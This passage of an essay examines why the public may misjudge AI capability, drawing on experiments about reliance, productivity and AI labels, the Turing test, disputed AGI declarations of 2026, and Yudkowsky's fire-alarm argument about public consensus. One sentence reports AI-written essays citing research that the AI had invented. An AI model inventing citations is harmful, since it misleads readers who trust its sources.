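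A newer experiment weakens the case. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams reduced bids by only one or two cents more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

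Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear. In their experiment, the errors all fell at one end of the range of difficulty, and participants saw a summary before bidding. An ordinary user sees a few scattered failures and has to guess the pattern. Participants also seem to have been cautious in general. Someone who expects the tool to succeed with probability *p* should bid up to *p* × 50 cents, so a bid of 27 cents corresponds to a 54% chance of success, although the tool had succeeded nine times out of ten in the demonstration. Participants may have bid less partly because they disliked gambling or doubted their own instructions to the tool.

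Treating AI like a person can also make people expect too much of it. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose between a human and an AI on two types of problem. The AI got 66% of each type right, while humans got 78% of the easy type and 23% of the hard type. After 60 rounds of feedback, participants made a final choice for ten problems of each type. The best choice was the human for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which gives an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Choosing the AI for everything gives 13.2. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

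Dreyfuss and Raux conclude from their model of this habit that people will adopt AI too late and then use it for too much. If public opinion works the same way, people could dismiss AI for as long as it makes silly mistakes, then decide it is better at everything once it impresses them enough, even though humans still lead at many tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found a similar risk of overconfidence. They collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate, but when they did revise it, they did so in predictable ways. The researchers used these patterns to predict which questions people would trust each model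 with. Where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers led people to trust the larger models with questions those models got wrong.

The models in both 2024 papers are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do today. How people reason from one answer to the next has probably changed less.

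### Work with an AI label

People can also see good work and rate it lower because they think AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicion in book reviews, summarises several experiments. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled as AI-made. In 13 others, with more than 3,000 participants, telling people that someone had used AI reduced trust, even among those who had already suspected it. An older study found that readers preferred news articles with a human byline to identical ones they believed a computer had written.

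These are good experiments because only the label on the work changes. *Know Your Author* (2026), a paper on short fiction, points out that much other research compares different human and AI works, so the human ones may have been better. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), by Cun, Ren and colleagues, has this problem. Participants rated the logic of two unlabelled essays on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI. Those who had received some instruction in logic gave the AI essay an average of 3.46 and the human essay 3.78. Those who hadn't gave them 3.56 and 4.20. About nine in ten participants correctly guessed which essay came from AI. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing opinions of AI influenced their ratings, but with only one essay of each kind they can't rule out that the human essay was more logical. Some raters also gave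 the AI essay too much credit, praising it for citing research although AI had invented the citations.

Someone can admit that AI paints as well as any artist and still rate its painting lower because nobody meant anything by it, so a lower rating isn't necessarily a lower estimate of what AI can do. Lower ratings for news articles and essays labeled as AI-written are more relevant, since credibility and logic are closer to ability. These labels could delay recognition of AI's ability even among people who look at the evidence. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that the penalty for AI-written text appears where readers believe that some texts come from AI and some don't, so it might fade if people came to assume that AI had written nearly everything.

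### Straight lines and curves

A common explanation of why people underrate AI is that they expect it to improve linearly when it improves exponentially. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes this argument, crediting the physicist Albert Bartlett and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but does not test it against people's actual expectations of AI.

The LEAP panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon allow a rough check on whether people expect slow AI progress because they have a poor sense of exponential growth. The public expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2037. A straight line from its value in spring 2026 through the public's forecast for December 2026 would reach eight hours in the first half of 2029, so a poor sense of exponential growth can't by itself explain the later date. Many respondents may have had no trend in mind, or may have expected progress to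 run into obstacles.

They could turn out to be right about the obstacles. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that it had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. They aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make their own forecast. METR's later value for Claude Mythos Preview shows little sign of slowing, but it is very imprecise. If growth slows, old impressions will stay roughly correct for longer, and the factors of 8 and 64 will be too high.

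### Demonstrations and confident answers

People who never use AI hear about it from others, and the most surprising results spread most widely. The forum post *Public beliefs about AI behavior anchor to the right tail of performance* argues that companies show their best results, the news media pick the most striking of these, and the public then judges AI by performances far better than usual. It cites a Microsoft estimate that only 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in 2025, so most people couldn't compare the publicity with their own experience. The argument is plausible, but the post has no data on what people believe, and videos of AI failures also spread widely.

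People notice flaws most easily in the work they know best, so a demonstration of AI can mislead them about other kinds of work. Furze asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to make an impressive video and went to bed. In almost three hours it wrote a mapping program, designed an eco-tourism retreat in 3D, edited a film about its own work and narrated it with a copy of his voice. He found the script dreadful and the buildings ugly, but the editing impressed him, and he admits that this was partly because he isn't a video editor. Similarly, a lawyer may overrate AI as an architect while thinking it falls short as a lawyer.

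Users can also trust AI's answers too much while working with it. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, describes two experiments in which some 500 people, half of them using AI, answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. After each task they judged how well they had done, and those who used AI overestimated their performance. The HIIT researchers think current tools don't encourage people to reflect on their mistakes. If a person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, using it more will not correct their opinion of it.

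### How much time people think AI saves

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the time people expected AI to save with the time it actually saved on 24 simple tasks, in three studies with 2,691 participants. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not clearly different from zero. They estimated well how long they would take alone, but they expected the work to take 43 seconds with AI when it took 86. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, because most of the time went on writing instructions and reading the reply.

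Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to realise that they would be faster without it.

These results show that people overestimate how useful AI is for small jobs, which is different from overestimating its ability. One task was to add 27 and 56. AI can do this perfectly, but using it is still a waste of time. Someone could overestimate the time saved and still be right that AI is better at arithmetic than they are.

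The best-known result of this kind comes from METR's trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. With AI, tasks took 19% longer, although the programmers believed that it had saved them about a fifth of their time, an error of roughly 40 percentage points. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results of a follow-up that had started the previous August:

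| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true time saving is likely to be larger than the measured one. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much.

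Programmers do seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI will help them. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous analyst TFD (2026) used the follow-up data to estimate a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that the programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Anyone who still quotes the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI is also relying on an old impression, even though it came from a careful experiment.

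### What people believe about current systems

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, all close to Karpathy's second group. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value differ because people use AI for extras, such as an interactive chart that would have taken days to make without AI and wasn't very important.

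METR has several reasons to suspect that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people repeatedly claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. METR could inspect published work by two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but the trial had measured a slowdown in that period, though it studied different people and measured a different quantity. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been the most willing to reply.

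People who rely on an old free version could therefore underrate what the best models can do, while people who use those models all day could overrate how much they gain from them. We can't infer from either error how far AI is from outperforming humans at every task, because the first group asks questions that are too easy and the second group does work that is too specialised.

Other surveys mix beliefs about AI's ability with feelings about it. Dubach reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, the share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 70% to 60%. This measures attitudes, which can worsen even as the tools improve. In the same survey, 46% didn't trust the accuracy of AI's output, and 66% complained of answers that were "almost right but not quite". That complaint is better evidence of what programmers thought AI could do, but it doesn't show that they saw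 no progress, because an almost-right answer may still be much better than last year's.

Worry is an even poorer guide to what people think AI can do. A nurse who has seen a chatbot make up a dose may worry because she thinks AI is worse than people at her work. A translator who has lost clients to AI may worry because he thinks it is at least good enough to replace him. Both would tell a pollster that they are concerned. To find out whether the public recognises what AI can do, researchers would have to ask people whether the best current system does particular tasks better than a skilled person, then compare the answers with test results from the same month.

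## How the standard for machine intelligence changes after each success

People can know exactly what an AI system has done and still deny that it took intelligence. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field first published in 1979, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler later defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

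Taken literally, Tesler's definition means that no machine could ever be intelligent. In the invented example with ten tasks, AI outperforms people at all ten by year 23, so none of them would then require intelligence, even when a person did them. Few people would accept that conclusion, but someone who applied the definition to one task at a time could reach year 23 without finding any of AI's successes impressive.

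Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess then suddenly mattered less in debates about intelligence. Hofstadter has since argued that people change what counts as "real intelligence" to keep humans distinct from machines.

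### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran a simpler version in which each judge talked to only one partner, a person or a machine (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023; *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024). They later ran the full version (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025).

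| Year | Model | How often judges took the AI for a human | How often judges took real people for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 73% | 27% |

The 2025 percentages add up to 100 because the judge had to choose which of the two partners was human. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so it seemed more human than the people it competed with.

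The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 users of Prolific, an online research platform. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, usually writes fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. Students took it for the person in 69% of games, and Prolific users in 76%. Without the character, that fell to 36%. The judges weren't just guessing, since they took ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, for the person in only 23% of games.

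The interrogators in GPT-4.5's Turing test mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. GPT-4.5 therefore passed partly by hiding what it knew. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything would have to do the same to pass, because answering hard questions in both law and chemistry within seconds would reveal that it was a machine.

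According to Scientific American, the result "barely made the news" because people had already raised the standard. The magazine gives no count of articles, so its claim about coverage is an impression. Some people may also have ignored the result because they already believed that AI could pass for human. Jones and Bergen had announced a year earlier that people couldn't tell GPT-4 from a human, and by 2025 many people had talked to a chatbot themselves.

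### What people call essential to being human

In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published experiments on a related reaction, which they also called the AI effect. They divided 20 human attributes into "shared" ones that people think AI can have, such as using logic or language, and "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality or beliefs. They gave half of about 800 people an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half an article about trees. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, those who had read about AI rated attributes such as personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human than the others did.

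The paper contains five studies with 5,111 participants in total, and some of the studies were designed to rule out other explanations. All five come from the same two researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable. Statistically significant differences can also be small. With 400 people in each group, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations is enough to reach significance.

Santoro and Monin asked what makes someone human, which is a different question from what makes something intelligent. A reader who decides that morality matters more than logic to being human may still believe that AI can reason. Readers also gave their ratings just after reading an article, so their views may not last. In a post on the study, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology asks whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new distinctions.

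If AI became good at the "distinctive" attributes too, people might lower their opinion of humans instead of looking for another difference. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants credited machines that had social and emotional abilities with a humanlike mind, and then judged actual people to be less human.

Many people also hold AI to a standard that no performance test can show it has met. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel, to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any task in the survey. The public's median estimates were a 5% chance that AI already had such experience and a 60% chance that people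 could tell if it did. Someone who thinks a judge must have feelings could read many excellent rulings by an AI and still say that it wasn't really judging. This isn't an example of the AI effect, because people held the standard before any machine met it.

### The AGI declarations of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" (The Hornet). He told reporters that he had once expected a single big moment, but that AGI had come in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026).

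Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI.

Huang had already declared AGI in March, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that this was an unusual definition of AGI. Huang was thinking of an app that becomes briefly popular. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

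Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports. ARC Prize called Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The consultancy Forrester called Astra AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

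| Who | Is Astra AGI? | What they mean by AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Yes, in his personal view | No definition at the briefing; earlier in 2026, AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer |
| Huang | Yes | No definition in September; in March, AI that can build a billion-dollar company |
| Forrester | Yes, but barely competent | Software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools |
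| ARC Prize | Not claimed | A system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can |
| Marcus | No | Ten criteria, of which Astra meets one or two |

OpenAI itself has used two definitions of AGI. Its charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but the company has elsewhere used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans the looser wording refers to, and what the systems would be smarter at. Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here.

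These definitions differ so much that several of these people could be right at once. None of them claimed that AI was superior on every task, and some of the definitions have little to do with that. ARC Prize's definition is about how efficiently a system learns. If a machine needed a million times more practice than a person to learn each skill, but then did every task better than anyone, ARC Prize could still correctly say that it wasn't AGI.

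Nobody seems to have settled the dispute since. On September 10 the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. In October's Cybernews poll, a few AI researchers went further than either man and said that superintelligence already existed.

### When it is fair to change the standard

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit the result. Forrester complains that critics such as Marcus keep pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that others have weakened the term. They say it originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, but some people now use it for high benchmark scores or the ability to do much economically useful work.

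Changing the standard is justified if a machine can pass the test without the general ability that the test was supposed to indicate. The change is suspect, however, if people think of this objection to the test only after seeing the result. A change can be both justified and suspect, because people often don't know that a narrow machine can pass a test until one does.

Chess was such a case. The strength of a test as evidence is the ratio

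*P*(pass | general ability) / *P*(pass | no general ability)

Suppose that before 1997 someone thought a machine with general intelligence had a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion, and a machine without it had a 1% chance. A win would then have multiplied the odds that the machine had general intelligence by 90. But Deep Blue won, and it could do nothing except play chess. If that raises the 1% to 80%, the next machine's win multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. The objection that winning at chess doesn't show general intelligence came late for anyone who had shared Hofstadter's guess, but it was correct, and anyone could check it. It doesn't apply to people, because a child who plays chess well can't examine 200 million positions a second and probably uses abilities that help with other things.

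Long before a machine passed the Turing test, critics objected that human judges are too easy to fool. Jones and Bergen cite papers from 1964 and 1995 that make this argument, and ELIZA's 23% partly supports it. Sceptics can therefore fairly deny that GPT-4.5's result proves general intelligence, but the result does show that AI can replace a stranger in a short conversation without the other person noticing. Jones and Bergen suggest harder versions of the test, with longer conversations, expert judges or rewards for correct answers. A sceptic who would find one of these convincing should say so before a model passes it.

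ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI also passes this check, because ARC Prize says it ruled out a perfect score as proof of AGI from the start. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize's later changes mostly helped the models. When OpenAI complained in July about the standard harness, ARC Prize defended it as the fairest way to compare companies, according to The Decoder. Since September, it has also published results that use the developers' own features. It also admitted it was wrong to expect that models would keep needing more actions than people.

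ARC Prize put AGI in the name of its benchmark, and it makes a new version whenever models master the old one. It says a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, but it can still be criticized for not saying what result would be enough to show that AGI had arrived. Unless it specifies one, no score on the benchmark can count as showing that AGI is here.

Marcus's ten criteria also predate Astra. He and Brundage agreed on them at the end of 2024 as the terms of a bet. They include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which almost no human can do, so Forrester has reason to say that they require more than AGI. But they are about right for judging whether AI outperforms humans at every task, since that means comparing it with the best human. Forrester also complains that Marcus helped write a different definition of AGI, the one on cognitive abilities described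 at the start. Marcus chose between the two standards after Astra's release, which is a milder form of moving the goalposts.

Forrester published its own criteria in August 2025. The lowest stage, which Astra is supposed to have reached, requires AI to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system would need little of the generality that "artificial general intelligence" implies to meet that standard. Huang's September claim can't be tested because he gave no definition.

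### Whether one event could settle it

A single success can't prove that AI is better than humans at every task, since humans might still be better at another one. But people sometimes accept evidence that falls short of proof, and one event can settle a narrower question. After AlphaGo's public matches, hardly anyone disputed that AI was better at Go, because everyone had agreed on the rules beforehand.

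People haven't agreed on what counts as "every task", so a result that convinced one person could leave others unconvinced. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Marcus is waiting for AI to write great books. Many members of the public may want to know that an AI therapist feels something, which no accepted test could show. The Hornet distinguishes four thresholds that people call AGI, from reasoning to moral behaviour, and argues that AI has reached only the lowest.

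In place of a single event, the best evidence that AI outperforms humans at every task would probably be a long series of human failures. Someone could offer a large prize for finding a task, including a physical one, at which a person could still beat the best AI. If thousands of people tried for several years and nobody won, it would be hard to argue that many such tasks remained. But the result would come only years after AI had passed people at the last task, and the contest couldn't cover tasks where people can't agree on how to judge the results.

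The date might stay uncertain. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who wrote in January that AGI was already here and that nobody would ever know exactly when it had arrived. Brockman made a similar point when he reposted Huang's declaration, saying the AGI era might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one". If AI came to outperform humans at every task in this way, people could later agree that it had happened, even though nobody could have announced it on the day.

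## Why private belief may not become public agreement

Most people could come to think that AI had overtaken them and still not say so, because each of them might expect the others to disagree. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn about superhuman AI, argued that something like this would happen with AGI. He was writing against the idea of waiting for a clear sign before starting work on AI safety. His argument has five steps:

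1. A person who sees an ambiguous sign of danger, such as smoke under a door, looks at how other people react and tries to seem calm while doing so. The others do the same, so everyone sees a calm room.
2. A fire alarm ends this. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.
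3. Every sign that AGI is close will be open to argument. After each success, people can say that the task was easier than they had thought, and sometimes they will be right. People outside the leading project also don't know what it has worked out, so they judge the distance by how hard the problem looks to them.
4. No event short of a working AGI will therefore make it common knowledge that AGI is near.
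5. Anyone who waits for such an event before acting will wait until it is too late.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years but feels too uncertain to act. Yudkowsky suggests that they imagine everyone else also gave it 50% and thought it right to act. If acting then feels much easier, they were hesitating because of what other people think, not because the date is uncertain.

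### Experts who did not see it coming

To show how hard the signs are to read, Yudkowsky cites leading experts who misjudged advances in their own fields. The quotations are roughly accurate, but some are better documented than others.

| Expert | Forecast | What happened | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright | 1901: nobody will fly for fifty years | He and his brother flew in December 1903 | His own recollection in a 1908 speech |
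| Ernest Rutherford | 1933: power from splitting atoms is "moonshine" | Fission discovered in December 1938, first reactor in December 1942 | Press reports of a speech |
| Enrico Fermi | 1939: a 10% chance of a chain reaction in uranium | He ran the first reactor in December 1942 | Later recollections of the physicist Leo Szilard |

Wright made his remark to his brother after a disappointing season of glider trials, so he may have been expressing frustration more than forecasting. Fermi is an even weaker example. Yudkowsky writes that Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible. In Szilard's account, Fermi had called it a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it. Within weeks, experiments at Columbia University showed that splitting uranium releases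 extra neutrons, and Fermi went on to build the reactor. He gave the idea a modest chance, tested it and changed his mind quickly, roughly as a good forecaster should.

In his speech, Rutherford was talking about the methods available in 1933, which used far more energy than they released. He can't have meant fission, as Yudkowsky says, because nobody discovered fission until five years later. Szilard read a report of the speech, disagreed, and soon thought of the chain reaction. So one person did foresee nuclear energy, but the public had no reason to believe an obscure refugee over the most famous nuclear physicist in Britain.

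The public learned of both the airplane and the nuclear reactor later than the experts did. Many people doubted the Wrights' reports until Wilbur flew in front of crowds in France in August 1908, more than four and a half years after the first flight. The reactor stayed secret for two years and eight months, until after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. Anyone who said in 1955 that fusion power stations were more than fifty years away, for example, was right. But Yudkowsky's claim is more limited. He thinks people say "fifty years" when they don't know how to do something, and that not knowing feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before.

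If AI depends on a few insights that arrive at random, even a perfect forecaster will be surprised when the last one comes. Similarly, someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect 20 more rolls at the start, and should still expect 20 more just before the final roll. But the die is a poor model of steady trends, and AI progress since 2022 has looked more like one of those than a series of lucky rolls.

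Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd forecast was correct, but models were scoring about 90% by the end of 2019, within three years of the conference.

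### People in a room full of smoke

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the experiment behind the fire-alarm argument in 1968. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the experimenters blew white smoke through a wall vent and waited up to six minutes for somebody to report it.

| Who was in the room | Participants | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
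| One participant with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three participants together | 24, in 8 groups | Somebody in 3 of the 8 groups (38%) |

If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, each would have had a 25% chance of not reporting the smoke. The chance that at least one of three reported it would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Eight groups are too few to estimate the true figure precisely, but the difference between 98% and 38% is far too large to be due to chance.

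The silent participants said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was harmless, so the result doesn't show that people recognised a fire and hid their fear. *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace's (2021) reply to Yudkowsky, quotes the original paper's report that many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. People alone noticed it in about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

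If the public reacts to AI in the same way, agreement would be harder to reach than Yudkowsky's argument implies. People who hide a belief can reveal it as soon as they feel safe, but people who react this way would have no hidden belief to reveal, because their neighbours' calm would have convinced them that nothing was happening.

A second experiment by Latané and Darley removed embarrassment as a factor by putting participants in separate rooms, where they couldn't see one another's reactions. Each heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. The usual explanation is that each person leaves it to the others to help.

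These percentages are for single participants. The victim needs only one helper, so if real groups of listeners had acted independently at these rates, the chance of getting help would have been:

- one listener: 85%
- two listeners: 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86%
- five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

Each person was less likely to help in a larger group, but the victim would have been no worse off. In the smoke experiment, where participants could see each other's calm faces, a group was less likely to report the smoke than one person alone. Public opinion about AI is probably more like the smoke experiment, since people constantly see how others talk about it.

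A 2011 review by Fischer and colleagues, which CNM summarises, combined more than 105 studies with over 7,500 participants. It supports the bystander effect, finding that people generally helped more when fewer others were present. The difference was smaller when the need for help was obvious, and in some situations, such as those that called for physical strength, people were more willing to help when others were present.

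Groups do worst when the evidence is ambiguous. A benchmark score is about as ambiguous as smoke from a vent. A robot that rewires a house in front of its owner is clearer evidence, closer to a person on the ground calling for help. But the experiments lasted a few minutes and mostly involved strangers, whereas people have years to discuss what they have seen of AI with friends.

### One person's threshold

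A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, published in 1978, shows how much public behaviour can depend on very small differences between people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will act too. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the act can also be saying in public that AI outperforms humans at everything. At each step,

number who speak next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number speaking now

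In a group of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks even if no one else has. That leads the person with threshold 1 to speak, and those two lead the person with threshold 2 to speak. After 100 steps, everyone has spoken.

If one threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody else is willing to be second. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a researcher who interviewed both crowds in private could hardly tell the one where everybody speaks from the one where 99 people keep quiet.

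Public silence or agreement is therefore poor evidence of what people privately believe. In the first crowd, the person with a threshold of 99 speaks only because all the others have, and might know nothing about AI.

The second crowd is easy to set off. If either of the two people with threshold 2 speaks before that threshold is met, the other follows, and then everyone else does. A small piece of good evidence that lowered every threshold by one would have the same effect. This crowd doesn't need an alarm, which acts on everyone at once because each person hears it and knows that the rest have heard it.

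In a real crowd, it can be much harder to get people to start speaking up. A person's threshold is the number of others who must speak before they will. If nobody has a threshold between 1 and 10, at least 11 people have to speak without encouragement before anyone joins them. People also see only part of the crowd. A programmer whose colleagues all use the newest agents may think everybody already agrees that AI will soon outperform humans at every task, while a teacher in the same town may never have heard anyone say so. Thresholds can also rise. Someone who repeated a forecast of AGI by 2025, and whose colleagues later brought up the mistake, may wait for more people to speak first next time.

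### Whether partial warnings can replace an alarm

Grace accepts that people hold back when others are watching, but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about alarms, because people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, the ten people who died had all been in its restaurant, where witnesses said some customers wanted to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure this explains the deaths.

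She suspects that when people do leave, as in schools and student housing, it is partly because someone in authority will be annoyed if they don't. In that case, their leaving doesn't show how frightened they are. She guesses that alarms help mostly by waking people who are asleep or alerting those who haven't seen the fire.

In her view, groups usually become concerned in stages. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each step makes the next less awkward. Her historical examples fit this pattern. Small groups of scientists were investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence for it in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few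 biologists. It led to the Asilomar conference on safety, although other scientists opposed those biologists until the end.

These examples show that people can act on a risk before everyone agrees about it, which is a good answer to Yudkowsky's advice. They are weaker evidence about what the public would know. A few hundred biologists could set rules for their own laboratories, and governments could ban a chemical in spray cans, while most voters had no opinion on either. AI that outperformed humans at every task would matter to nearly everyone, and a small, well-informed group is least able to stand in for the public on an issue like that.

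Grace also doubts that fear of looking scared explains most of the hesitation. She thinks she would find it just as awkward to leave a room of people filling in questionnaires if she saw hundred-dollar bills falling outside the window. The difficulty may be standing out for any reason. If so, people may be as reluctant to call AI astonishingly good as to call it dangerous.

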